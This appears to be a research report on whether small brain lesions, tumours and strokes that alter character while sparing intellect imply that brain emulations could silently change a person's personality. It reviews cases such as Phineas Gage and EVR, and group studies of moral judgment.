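# Personality change after small brain perturbations as evidence on how faithful a brain emulation must be

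## Brain emulation, fidelity and what counts as personality change

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular brain, not only its outward behaviour. Nobody has built one of a human being, and for animals only parts of the method work. Most writing on the subject is about how finely the brain would have to be scanned and how much computing power the model would need. A less often discussed problem is that small errors in an emulation might change the person's personality, as small brain injuries sometimes do. Some patients with such injuries do as well as ever on tests of intelligence and memory, yet their families find them changed, perhaps impulsive where they used to be careful, or indifferent to people they used to love.

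### From scan to running model

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University, divided brain emulation into scanning the brain, interpreting the scan as a software model, and running the model. Later authors still use the report's definitions.

Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which technicians fix the dead brain chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and follows every neuron from one section to the next. Human proofreaders then correct the places where the software has split one neuron in two or merged two into one. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses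 (the contacts between them).

To run a connectome as a simulation, modellers attach equations to each neuron. In one of the simplest models, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the cell adds up incoming current while its voltage leaks back towards a resting value. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the cell fires and resets. This model requires a threshold and a leak rate for each neuron, and a strength and a sign (excitatory or inhibitory) for each synapse. Electron microscope images show few of these values directly, so modellers infer the rest. In mouse cortex, for instance, the size of a synapse predicts its strength fairly well. The computer then advances all the equations in small time steps, while a simulated or robotic body supplies sensory input and carries out movements.

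Such a model is an emulation only if it works for the right reasons. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the state of a brain as $x(t)$, its inputs as $I$ and its outputs as $O(t)$, with

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t)).$$

A model with its own rules $F$ and $G$ *simulates* the brain if its outputs stay within some tolerance of the brain's for the same inputs. It *emulates* the brain if $F$ is also the same as $f$, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

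Taken strictly, the formal definition is too demanding, because brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which a minute initial difference grows until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a weaker standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's normal noise, so that the emulation follows a course the original might have followed. This standard is reassuring about character, since people stay recognisably themselves despite a great deal of neural noise, but it is less so if the errors all push in one direction instead of varying as noise does.

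### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom also ranked the things that an emulation project might achieve.

| Level | Name | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, 1b | Parts list; complete scan | An inventory of the brain's components; a full three-dimensional image |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and inventory combined, with each scanned object matched to an object in the model |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as a sleeping or waking state |
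| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of typical human behaviour and capacity to learn |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, and closer to that brain than to any other |
| 6a | Social role-fit or person emulation | Acceptance in a social role; at the limit, people who know the original cannot tell the two apart |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the kind the original would have had |
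| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A true continuation of the original person |

For level 5, an individual brain emulation, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* requires correct internal and behavioural responses and most of the original's memories and skills. It does not mention character, although "correct responses" could include it. For an emulated animal, it also requires that an observer be able to recognise the particular familiar animal, which comes close to requiring the same temperament. But the main criterion is lenient, because it requires only that the emulation be more like the original brain than like any other. A man made reckless by a frontal injury still has a brain more like his own former brain than like anyone else's, and he may well keep his memories and skills. By those two criteria, his injured brain would count as an individual emulation of the healthy one.

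Level 6a would catch more, because its judges are people who know the original. Sandberg and Bostrom left 6a, 6b and 6c aside as poorly understood and hard to turn into a procedure. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues also excluded personality preservation from their scope, although their table of scales for rating emulations has a column for "personality-defining characteristics", ranging from no traits to a complete profile.

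Judging an emulation requires a measure of degree as well as a set of levels. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, define fidelity as how closely the characteristics of an emulation match those of the real person whose scans it was made from. These include general human characteristics as well as individual traits, skills and memories. They would measure the match in both neural activity and behaviour by comparing scores on many tests. The goal is likeness, so a dyslexic person's emulation should be dyslexic. By the same reasoning, a bad-tempered person's emulation should be bad-tempered, and an unexplained improvement in temper would count as an error. Linssen and Koene concede that an overall index of fidelity is hard to define. Such an index also calls for caution because the average match across many tests can stay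 high even when a single trait has changed a lot.

### Leaving detail out

No computer could follow every molecule in a brain for any useful length of time. Brain emulation therefore depends on scale separation, the assumption that large-scale events do not depend on the details of much smaller ones, so a model can leave those details out. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser. Its light comes from atoms interacting with an electromagnetic field, but a physicist can compute how the beam grows and decays without tracking the atoms. In a turbulent fluid, however, small eddies affect large ones, so a model has to include eddies of every size.

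Whether the brain resembles the laser or the fluid is an empirical question, and Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation would be infeasible if no such cut-off existed. They listed eleven levels of detail, from abstract computational modules down to quantum interactions. In a poll at the 2007 workshop behind their report, most participants placed the necessary detail between level 4 (networks of spiking neurons) and level 6 (which adds the concentrations of transmitters and metabolites). One participant, John Fiala, thought that capturing what is specific to an individual would take at least level 4; others thought it would take at least level 5, which adds the electrical properties of cell membranes. An informal poll of enthusiasts is weak evidence, and experimenters have influenced a sensory decision by stimulating a single neuron, which is some evidence on the other side.

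The assumption covers only what the modeller omits below the cut-off, so a missing connection or a wrong threshold above it could still change character. The cut-off may also differ between mental faculties. Temperament, for example, might depend more than arithmetic does on slow chemical signals, including hormones from the rest of the body. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some writers think reproducing a person's baseline temperament and drives requires simulating the original body's chemistry, while others think lasting traits reside in the brain's structure and hormones only produce passing states.

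### Where the field stands

By September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers had complete synapse-level connectomes only for small animals, chiefly the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. They had also reconstructed a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample was also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the brain, and proofreaders had finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. A Chinese group has run a human-sized computer model, with 86 billion neurons, on some 14,000 graphics processors, but the model's connections come from brain scans with a resolution of three millimetres, so it does not contain any person's actual wiring.

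In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fruit fly brain based on a real connectome, with more than 127,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. They fitted only one free parameter, a global scale for synaptic strength. Tested against experiments on living flies, mostly on feeding and grooming, the model got 91 percent of 164 predictions right, which is striking for such a simple model. However, only the wiring and the number of contacts were measured. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, everything else is either another model's prediction or one value assigned to the whole brain. For example, all the neurons share the same threshold. The model therefore loses any individual differences that lie in such values. Even genetically identical flies differ individually, with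 some preferring to turn left and others right for days on end. All flies feed and groom, so a model can predict both correctly without resembling any particular fly.

Many models also keep their synapses fixed. They include forward dynamics, which govern how neurons respond to inputs from moment to moment, but not update rules, which govern how neurons and synapses change over hours to years through learning and chemistry. To estimate computing requirements, Zanichelli and colleagues used two reference models, both without long-term plasticity, and noted that the pair "bracket many modeling efforts today". Emulations of this kind could not form new memories. Most models also largely omit neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits work.

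In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is senior scientist, connected the fly model to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports the company's claim that this was the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours, and its plans to emulate a mouse and eventually a human. Amateur demonstrations followed the release of a newer fly connectome. Mineault (2026) examined them in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that most of the demonstrations whose source he could find do not run the full loop from sensation to movement. A contributor to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* expects the first human emulation within decades, not years.

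### The regions involved, and the clinical term

Several of the regions that matter most for character lie in the frontal lobes. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is their lower middle part. It overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex, the surface just above the eye sockets. Researchers draw the border between them in different places, so two studies that use different labels may concern much the same tissue. Both regions help a person judge what an outcome is worth and change course when others react badly. The anterior cingulate cortex curves along the inner face of each hemisphere and is involved in effort, motivation and detecting mistakes. The insula lies in the fold between the frontal and temporal lobes. It registers the state of the body and plays a part in disgust and empathy. The temporal pole, at the front tip of the temporal lobe, contributes to knowledge of people and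 concepts.

The basal ganglia, deep in the brain, form loops with the frontal cortex that help select actions and build habits. White matter consists of the insulated nerve fibres that link distant regions, so damage to it can cut off an area that is itself healthy. Each of these regions does more than this short summary describes.

Whether a lesion counts as small also depends on how it is measured. An adult brain has a volume of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres, so a lesion of one cubic centimetre takes up about a thousandth of it at most. At the density of the human sample described above, a cubic centimetre of cortex holds about 16 million neurons. A surgeon would call that lesion small, but the same damage in an emulation would mean 16 million missing components, all next to each other.

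Clinicians define "personality change" more strictly than most people do. Under DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, the diagnosis requires a persistent disturbance that departs from the patient's own previous pattern, evidence that a medical condition directly causes it, and resulting distress or impairment. Bullying therefore counts as a change in a man who used to be gentle, but not in a lifelong bully. Clinicians rely heavily on relatives and others who knew the patient before to establish the earlier pattern. They must also rule out delirium and other mental disorders. The manual sorts cases by their main feature, such as disinhibited, apathetic, aggressive or paranoid. Character is a person's lasting dispositions in social conduct, self-control, motivation and moral judgment, as distinct from intelligence and memory.

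### The argument in premises

In this report, a perturbation is any departure from a brain's normal state, whether it is a lesion, an electric current, a drug or a wrong parameter in a brain model.

1. Some small perturbations alter a person's character and spare the intellect.
2. An emulation will contain errors.
3. Some of these errors may act on the emulated brain as those perturbations act on a living one.
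4. The usual tests may not reveal it.

If all four hold, developers could in good faith certify an emulation whose character differs from the original's.

A few well-documented patient cases would be enough to establish the first premise, but showing how often such changes happen and how small a perturbation can cause them takes far more evidence.

The second is hardly in doubt. Linssen and Koene point to synapses that the reconstruction of a fruit fly larva's brain apparently missed, and they worry that similar omissions in a human scan would erase or distort memories, though they don't discuss character. Marking neurons with molecular barcodes has been proposed as an aid to tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with a 25-bit code, about 10 million neurons in a human brain would share both a barcode and a synaptic connection, before spatial information is used to tell any of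 them apart. They consider this good by present standards. Running the model adds more errors. For example, too long a time step makes neurons fire in artificial synchrony. And because quite different parameter values can produce similar output, a model may match the recordings used to fit it and still have the wrong values.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which also has the least direct evidence. There is no human emulation to examine, so researchers have to infer the effects of software errors from injured, stimulated and drugged brains. This analogy may hold better for some kinds of error than for others. For example, a stroke kills neighboring cells, while a tracing program may miss connections between neurons all over the brain.

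Current measures of emulation quality bear on the fourth premise. One of the most advanced benchmarks scores predictions of 30 seconds of neural activity in larval zebrafish, whereas a loss of tact or scruple may take months to show. Linssen and Koene propose mostly cognitive tests for human emulations. They also expect personality, needs and goals to shift because the person no longer has a biological body, so they suggest testing straight after the upload. Testing then is sensible, but their expectation would let people attribute any real defect of character to the loss of the body.

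This matters most to people who see emulation as a route to safe artificial intelligence. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon compared designing a powerful AI that would respect human interests to threading a needle. She argued that emulations of specific people are a relatively known quantity: "They have our values." They might therefore be better builders of advanced AI than laboratories in a hurried race. The contributor to Asimov Press began with a similar hope but has become less certain of it because AI is developing so quickly.

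Salamon assumed a copy exact enough to have the original's behaviour and goals. If an emulation's memory were ruined, the fault would be obvious and nobody would put it in charge of research. An emulation with a sound intellect but a weakened concern for others would look fit for the work, and Salamon expected developers to run copies of whatever version worked on all their hardware. She also noted that they could restart the same person and test again as often as they liked, which would help a good deal if the tests covered character.

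## Single patients with wounds, tumours and small strokes

The claim that brain damage can alter character and spare the intellect began with reports on single patients. The most famous is Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. His case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because his injury was large and his own doctor thought it had also harmed his intellect. Later patients with tumours or strokes are better evidence, though few of them had small damage that changed only their character.

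### Phineas Gage

On 13 September 1848, near Cavendish in Vermont, Gage was packing blasting powder into a hole in the rock when it exploded and shot his tamping iron through his head. He was 25. The iron was 110 centimetres long and 3.2 centimetres thick, and weighed six kilograms. It entered under the left cheekbone and came out through the top of the skull. Gage spoke within a few minutes and rode to his hotel sitting up in an ox cart. Infection then nearly killed him. He became delirious and later comatose, and improved only after his doctor, John Harlow, opened an abscess and let out eight ounces of pus.

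In April 1849 Gage asked for his job back. His employers had thought him their most capable foreman, but they now found his mind so changed that they refused. Harlow's 1868 lecture, *Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head*, reports that his friends said he was "no longer Gage", and describes him at that time as fitful, irreverent and grossly profane, obstinate yet unable to keep to any plan.

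Harlow thought the injury had also impaired Gage's intellect. He called Gage a child in his intellectual capacity, and concluded that his faculties were "decidedly impaired, but not totally lost". Gage's memory seems to have been less affected, since about a month after the accident Harlow found that he correctly remembered events from both before and after it. Modern summaries often omit the intellectual impairment. The 2026 study *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* repeats the claim that Gage had no impairment of memory or intelligence.

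Doctors disagreed about Gage even at the time. Henry Bigelow, a Harvard surgeon, observed him for some weeks and judged him "quite recovered in faculties of body and mind" in *Case of Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head* (1850). According to *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006), Harlow and Bigelow both had theoretical leanings. Harlow had studied under a professor who took phrenology seriously, the doctrine that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain. Bigelow came from a circle that thought one healthy hemisphere could do the work of two. Harlow put off discussing Gage's mind in his first report, so the full description of the change appeared twenty years after the accident. Until then Bigelow's version prevailed. Of 14 mentions of Gage in American medical journals before 1868, 11 followed Bigelow and none described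 a change in behaviour.

Nobody examined Gage's brain after his death, so researchers have to infer the damage from his skull. In *Mapping Connectivity Damage in the Case of Phineas Gage*, Van Horn, Irimia and colleagues (2012) used a CT scan of the skull to find the path of the iron that best fitted the holes and fractures. They then warped brain scans of 110 healthy right-handed men aged 25 to 36 to the shape of Gage's skull and projected the path through each one. On average, the iron would have destroyed 4.0 percent of the grey matter of the cortex and 10.7 percent of the white matter, though the white matter figure varied widely between the men (standard deviation 5.5 percentage points). If cortex and white matter each fill about half a litre, Gage lost roughly 20 cubic centimetres of cortex and 50 of white matter, about seventy times the volume of the one-cubic-centimetre lesion that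 a surgeon would call small.

The loss was also very uneven. In this model, the iron destroyed 91 percent of the left orbital sulcus, a groove on the underside of the frontal lobe, but did not cross the midline. An earlier reconstruction, by Hanna Damasio and colleagues in 1994, had put damage on both sides. Other men's brains can only suggest what Gage's looked like, but the overall scale of the loss is plausible. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a patient who survived an iron bar through the right frontal lobe and whose MRI scans showed a loss of 11.2 percent of that hemisphere's volume.

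Gage's later life raises doubts about how long the change lasted. He exhibited himself in New England and New York, worked in a livery stable for about a year and a half, then spent seven or eight years in Chile looking after horses and driving coaches. The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan, who has studied the surviving records, sets out the case for a recovery in the University of Akron's *Psychosocial Adaptation*. According to an 1860 advertisement, the coach from Valparaíso to Santiago left at four in the morning and took 13 hours to cover 110 miles. Macmillan infers that the driver also loaded luggage, collected fares and kept the passengers comfortable, and Gage would have had to do all this in a foreign country. Henry Trevitt, a doctor who had lived in Valparaíso, said he knew Gage well and that Gage had "no impairment whatever of his mental faculties".

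Macmillan suggests that the routine of the job helped Gage regain self-control. He compares Gage with a woman whose frontal lobes were damaged on both sides when she was 17. She behaved without inhibition for ten years, until a companion wrote out a list of household and personal tasks for her to do in the same order every day. After two years of this she could look after herself and do the housework and shopping, though she remained childish and rather irritable.

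The evidence from Chile shows more about Gage's employment than about his temper. Trevitt had not known him before the accident, and "mental faculties" need not include manners or scruples. Still, a man as unreliable as Gage is usually said to have been is unlikely to have kept such work for years. He started moving from one employer to another, "always finding something which did not suit him", only after epileptic seizures began a few months before his death. (Harlow dated the death to 1861, later historians to 1860.) According to the British Psychological Society's account of Macmillan's views, the damaged connections might explain Gage's behaviour in the first two or three years. A change that lasted two or three years would still be a change of character, but much less than permanent ruin.

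Researchers have been slow to recognise this. Schleim (2022), in *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science*, assessed 25 journal articles that mention Gage. Of these, 23 described a change of personality and 13 gave him psychopathic features such as frequent lying or violence, but only four mentioned that he later found work and led a fairly stable life. Harlow's lecture describes no violence, and the nearest thing in it to pathological lying is a recollection by Gage's mother that he entertained his small nephews and nieces with invented stories of his own adventures.

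### EVR and two patients who improved

The patient EVR is a much better example of a spared intellect. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described him in 1985 in *Severe disturbance of higher cognition after bilateral frontal lobe ablation*. He was an accountant who had become comptroller of a home-building firm, and he was married with two children and a leader in his community. When he was 35, changes in his personality led doctors to find a large meningioma, a benign tumour of the membranes around the brain. It had grown from the olfactory groove, just above the nasal cavity, and was pressing on both frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it, but the operation left him with damage to the orbital and lower inner surfaces of both lobes, a region that includes the vmPFC. The lesion must have been many times larger than a cubic centimetre.

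EVR went back to work after three months. He soon resigned to put his money into a building partnership with a former colleague whom the firm had dismissed, and he lost all his savings. Several later employers fired him, usually because he came late and was disorganised. His wife left him after many years of marriage, and he moved in with his parents. He remarried and divorced again. Later he considered marrying a woman 14 years older than himself, whom he was trying to persuade to finance a luxury travel business. He also struggled with small decisions. Eslinger and Damasio described him spending hours trying to choose a restaurant, comparing menus and seating and driving past each one to see how busy it was, without settling on one.

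EVR's memory tested as normal and his intelligence as well above average. The memory result warrants some caution, because studies of other patients with vmPFC lesions have had mixed results. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) reviews these studies. In one, patients could describe a single remembered moment as fully as healthy people. In another, they recalled much less of how a whole event had unfolded. But a memory deficit of this kind would not explain EVR's bankruptcy.

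Sources disagree about what exactly had changed in him. Eslinger and Damasio coined the term "acquired sociopathy" for his condition, and *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* (de Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues, 2019) describes a severe loss of social tact. Loring and Meador report that his manners and temper remained appropriate, and the events of his life fit their description at least as well. He chose bad partners and bad investments and could not keep to a timetable, but there is no sign that he was cruel. Someone who met him for an hour might have found him pleasant and able.

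His tumour grew slowly and his personality had started to change before the diagnosis, so his condition just before surgery cannot simply serve as the baseline. His case alone also cannot separate the effects of years of pressure from those of the operation. Some of his troubles must have made others worse, since losing his savings and his wife may in itself have led him to make worse decisions. Even so, the contrast between his test results and his life was large and lasted for years, and it is hard to explain without the lesion.

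Other patients have lost more frontal tissue and behaved better afterwards. K.M. fractured his skull at 16, damaging both frontal lobes. He developed severe epilepsy and became violent, stubborn and destructive, and he seemed to enjoy frightening his neighbours. When he was 27, the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of the mass of both frontal lobes to stop the seizures. Two months later K.M. scored 94 on an intelligence test, up from 83 on a different version before the operation. Loring and Meador recount that he became considerate and good-humoured. His relatives said he was his "old self", and he later served in the army until a seizure ended his service.

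The psychologist Donald Hebb, who studied K.M. with Penfield, concluded that a small area of diseased tissue can do more harm than cleanly removing a larger area, because the diseased tissue disturbs the healthy brain around it. If he was right, the volume of a lesion is a poor guide to its effect on character. Similarly, a group of neurons firing at the wrong times in an emulation might do more harm than if the same group were missing.

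*Positive Emotions from Brain Injury* (Mendez and Parand, 2020) describes a man who acquired a new character, whereas K.M. seems to have returned to his earlier one. The man had suffered from depression and suicidal thoughts until police shot him in the head during an arrest, destroying much of the right frontal and right anterior temporal lobes and part of the left orbitofrontal cortex. Afterwards he remained cheerful, joked and punned constantly, and at 63 gave himself the highest possible score on a happiness scale. Even an improvement like this would be an error in an emulation. But his lesion was very large and his memory was profoundly impaired, so his case is not an example of a small or selective change. Mendez and Parand also concede that relief from depression, or from the strains of his former work as a minister, might explain part of his cheerfulness.

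### Tumours that go away and come back

*Right Orbitofrontal Tumor With Pedophilia Symptom and Constructional Apraxia Sign* (Burns and Swerdlow, 2003) describes a schoolteacher with no known history of sexual offences. He began to collect pornography, including images of children, and to visit prostitutes, then made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. A court convicted him and offered him a treatment programme instead of prison, but the programme expelled him for propositioning staff and other patients. The evening before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache, and doctors found a tumour pushing against his right orbitofrontal cortex. News reports called it egg-sized, which would mean roughly 50 cubic centimetres.

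After surgeons removed the tumour, the urges disappeared. The man completed a treatment programme, and seven months later he was allowed home. Some months after that, the headaches returned and he began secretly collecting pornography again. A scan showed that the tumour had grown back. Surgeons operated a second time, and the urges went away again.

This sequence is stronger evidence than a single before-and-after comparison. If doctors had known only that the man's conduct got worse and that he had a tumour, the tumour might have been a coincidence. He might have hidden such desires for years, or a crisis in his life might have brought them out. His improvement after the first operation makes coincidence less likely, since removing an unrelated tumour should not change his desires. But he might also have improved because he had been convicted and frightened, and people were watching him.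 The relapse and second recovery make these other explanations much less likely, because any other cause must have come and gone on the same timetable as the tumour. Psychologists use the same logic in experiments on one person, when they give a treatment, withdraw it and give it again.

The case still falls short of an experiment. Nobody chose when the tumour would return, and supervision had relaxed once the man was home, so he had more opportunity to act on his urges around the time the tumour regrew. Investigators also relied partly on what he told them about those urges. The sequence supports fairly well the claim that the tumour determined whether he restrained himself. It does not show whether the tumour created the desire or only weakened his control over it. He had been interested in pornography since adolescence, and he said that he knew his conduct was wrong. The effects also went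 beyond his sexual behaviour, since he had trouble copying simple drawings and writing legibly when the tumour was present.

Much less can be concluded from a recent Italian case, which lacks such a sequence. *Sexual assault by a gynecologist with two frontal lobe meningiomas* (Occhipinti, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor in his seventies who had practised for some four decades without a complaint. In October 2021 a patient accused him of sexually assaulting her during an examination, and said he had seemed oblivious to doing anything wrong. Two years later, when his speech and memory had become much worse, an MRI scan showed two meningiomas on the left side. The larger, at the front of the frontal lobe, measured 32 × 34 × 35 millimetres, and the smaller, lower and further back, measured 21 × 22 × 25 millimetres. Treated as ellipsoids, they have volumes of about 20 and 6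 cubic centimetres. The tissue around them was swollen, and the smaller one had pushed the middle of the brain to the right.

Surgeons removed both tumours in November 2023. The man partly regained his speech and movement and became aware that he was ill, but he still did not see the alleged conduct as wrong. He had also fallen in hospital and needed a second operation for bleeding inside the skull. By June 2024 he had severe dementia, and the court's expert found him unfit to stand trial.

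Occhipinti and colleagues think that the tumours contributed to his decline but were probably not its only cause. His score of 15 out of 30 on a brief cognitive test seemed low to them for tumours of that size and position, and they consider an underlying dementia possible. Nobody knows how large the tumours were in 2021. His wife and daughter, both doctors, recalled that he had become irritable and low-spirited in 2019 or 2020, but they had attributed this to retirement and reported it as a symptom only afterwards. He had stopped practising soon after the accusation, so there was no later conduct with patients to compare. The case is therefore weak evidence for a link between frontal tumours and misconduct. The legend about Gage also persists in the report, which introduces him as having become violent.

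Frontal meningiomas can cause mental changes that surgery reverses. *Neuroimaging Recommendations in Outpatients With Dementia* reports three such patients, including a 79-year-old man who had become apathetic and incontinent. His tumour was about five centimetres across, which would give it a volume of about 65 cubic centimetres if it were a sphere. Here too, apathy accompanied a decline in thinking.

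### Small strokes in the thalamus, caudate and insula

Strokes provide the smallest lesions in this literature. An infarct is a patch of tissue that dies when an artery is blocked, and neurologists call a deep infarct lacunar if it is no more than about 15 millimetres across. A sphere that wide has a volume of 1.8 cubic centimetres, less than two thousandths of an adult brain. An infarct this small can have large effects if it is in the thalamus, a relay station at the centre of the brain, or the caudate nucleus, a part of the basal ganglia, because many of the fibres that connect these structures in loops with the frontal cortex pass through a narrow space.

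*The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia in man* (Bhatia and Marsden, 1994) pooled 240 published cases. Of these, 13 percent had abulia, a loss of initiative and of spontaneous thought and feeling, and 4 percent had become disinhibited. Among patients with caudate damage, 28 percent had abulia. Mario Mendez and colleagues (1989) examined 12 patients with caudate lesions, nearly all of them infarcts. They found that damage to the upper outer part of the nucleus tended to make patients apathetic, while damage to the lower inner part tended to make them impulsive and inappropriate. Twelve patients are too few to establish this pattern, but if it holds more widely, a difference of a few millimetres in a lesion's location can determine whether a person becomes apathetic or impulsive.

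Although small, these strokes affect more than personality. Mendez and colleagues' patients did worse than healthy people on tests of attention, planning and recall. Infarcts of the medial thalamus often impair memory, because memory pathways run through the same small area. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues list reports of antisocial change after damage to the thalamus, the basal ganglia and the upper brainstem, but note that in most patients with lesions outside the vmPFC the change occurred alongside more basic symptoms, such as sleepiness and overeating. People would probably notice an error in an emulation sooner if it also caused such obvious symptoms than if it affected character alone.

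In *"Gourmand syndrome"* (1997), Marianne Regard and Theodor Landis described a milder and odder change. One of their first patients was a political journalist who could think of little but good food after a stroke on the right side of the brain, and who eventually became a food columnist. They then looked for the same preoccupation in 723 patients with known or suspected single lesions and found it in 36, or 5 percent. In 34 of those, the lesion involved the front part of the right hemisphere. The causes included tumours and injuries as well as strokes, so the perturbation was not always small.

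The 5 percent figure is useful because single-case reports rarely include the number of patients examined. But it applies only to patients whom doctors had referred for examination, and no one had measured their interest in food beforehand. The syndrome also shows that a lasting change in what a person cares about may be harmless. Doctors would have little reason to record such a change, and a family might mistake it for a new hobby.

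Nasir Naqvi and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison in *Damage to the Insula Disrupts Addiction to Cigarette Smoking* (2007). One patient, a heavy smoker who quit immediately after a stroke in the left insula, had told them that his body had forgotten the urge to smoke. They then questioned 69 people who had been smokers when they suffered brain damage. Of the 19 with damage to the insula, 13 had quit, compared with 19 of the 50 with damage elsewhere, a difference that could be chance. But 12 of the 13 quitters with insula damage had stopped at once and easily, without relapse or further urges, compared with only four of the 19 quitters with damage elsewhere.

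Any serious illness may persuade a smoker to stop, but the comparison group makes it unlikely that fright alone explains the missing urges. The evidence is weaker because patients described their cravings years later, and because strokes in the insula nearly always damage neighbouring tissue as well. Smoking is also not a character trait in the ordinary sense. Still, the study shows more convincingly than most single cases that local damage can remove a strong, long-standing motive while leaving people otherwise able to run their lives.

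### Why case reports are hard to generalise

Doctors publish cases that surprise them, such as that of a man who loses his job and two marriages after an operation, and usually don't report patients who go home unchanged. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2018 and found only 85 adequately described cases of acquired sociopathy from lesions of the frontal lobes and neighbouring regions, 48 with damage on both sides and 37 with damage on one. They chose the cases by behaviour, so their total doesn't show how many people with similar lesions behaved as before. They also cite patients with extensive damage to both frontal lobes and no sociopathy. Occhipinti and colleagues point out that most meningiomas cause no symptoms for a long time. Criminal cases add a further bias, because scans ordered after an arrest will produce reports in which a tumour and a crime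 occur together, while law-abiding people are not scanned for comparison.

Because of this selection, the 85 cases cannot show how likely a brain injury or an error in an emulation is to change personality.

Records of the earlier personality are also usually thin, and for Gage they amount to a few sentences. In his first report, *Passage of an Iron Rod through the Head*, Harlow credited him with temperate habits and "considerable energy of character". His employers' opinion was not published until 1868. Relatives of later patients have mostly described them after the diagnosis, when a tumour or a scandal may already have affected how the relatives remembered them. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues required evidence of a normal earlier personality, but they defined normal as being able to function in family, work and social life, which covers a very wide range of people. They also included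 five cases of malformations, most of them present from birth, with no earlier personality to compare.

The visible lesion is seldom all of the damage, because severed white matter also affects distant regions. In *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2015) reconstructed the pathways that the iron probably cut in Gage. These included the uncinate fasciculus, which links the orbitofrontal cortex to the front of the temporal lobe, as well as connections within the frontal lobes and the loop through the basal ganglia and thalamus. Even modern scans may not show the full extent of the damage. Many patients with vmPFC damage have had a burst aneurysm, and McCormick and colleagues note that the metal clip used to stop the bleeding can rule out an MRI scan.

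Swelling, infection and seizures enlarge the disturbance further, as they did in Gage. The lesion size given in a case report is therefore only a lower limit on the size of the perturbation. A patient with a two-centimetre hole may have had a much larger part of the brain working abnormally.

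## Moral judgment and relatives' ratings in groups of lesion patients

Group studies avoid some of the selection bias in case reports because researchers choose patients by the location of their brain damage, not by their behavior. The researchers compare these patients with healthy people and with patients who have damage elsewhere in the brain. They include the second group because any serious brain illness can change a person through fear, fatigue or the loss of a job. If patients with vmPFC damage differ from both groups, the likely cause is damage to that region rather than the experience of having been ill.

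Lesions are not randomly assigned, however, and damage confined to one region is so rare that a group may contain only five or six people. Researchers also seldom have test results from before the damage, so they have to compare patients with other people rather than with their earlier selves, but an emulation would have to match one particular person.

### Killing one to save many

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 short stories to six patients with damage to both sides of the vmPFC, twelve patients with damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people. Each story ended with a question about what the reader would do. In one, the reader is the captain of a submarine under an iceberg. An explosion has used up most of the oxygen and fatally injured a sailor, and the rest of the crew will reach the surface alive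 only if the captain shoots him. Philosophers call it utilitarian to shoot him because that saves the most lives, and deontological to refuse on the ground that killing is wrong whatever its benefits.

The vmPFC patients answered much like everyone else when a story had no moral content or posed a milder problem, such as whether to keep the cash from a lost wallet. They also rejected all eight proposals that were cruel and had little to recommend them, including one to leave a bleeding hiker by the road to protect a car's leather seats. But on the 13 dilemmas in which a repellent act would serve a greater good, as in the submarine case, their odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy people and 5.4 times those of the patients with other damage.

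*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports that the vmPFC patients said yes to 70.5 percent of these dilemmas. Given the odds ratio, the healthy people must have said yes to roughly a third.

Koenigs and colleagues attribute the result to a missing emotion. Most people feel revulsion at the thought of killing someone with their own hands, and this competes with the reasoning that the killing would save more lives. All six patients had abnormally weak skin responses to disturbing pictures, and a neuropsychologist who did not know the study's hypotheses rated their empathy, embarrassment and guilt as impaired, in most cases severely. They still knew the rules against harming people, which would explain why they rejected the selfish proposals.

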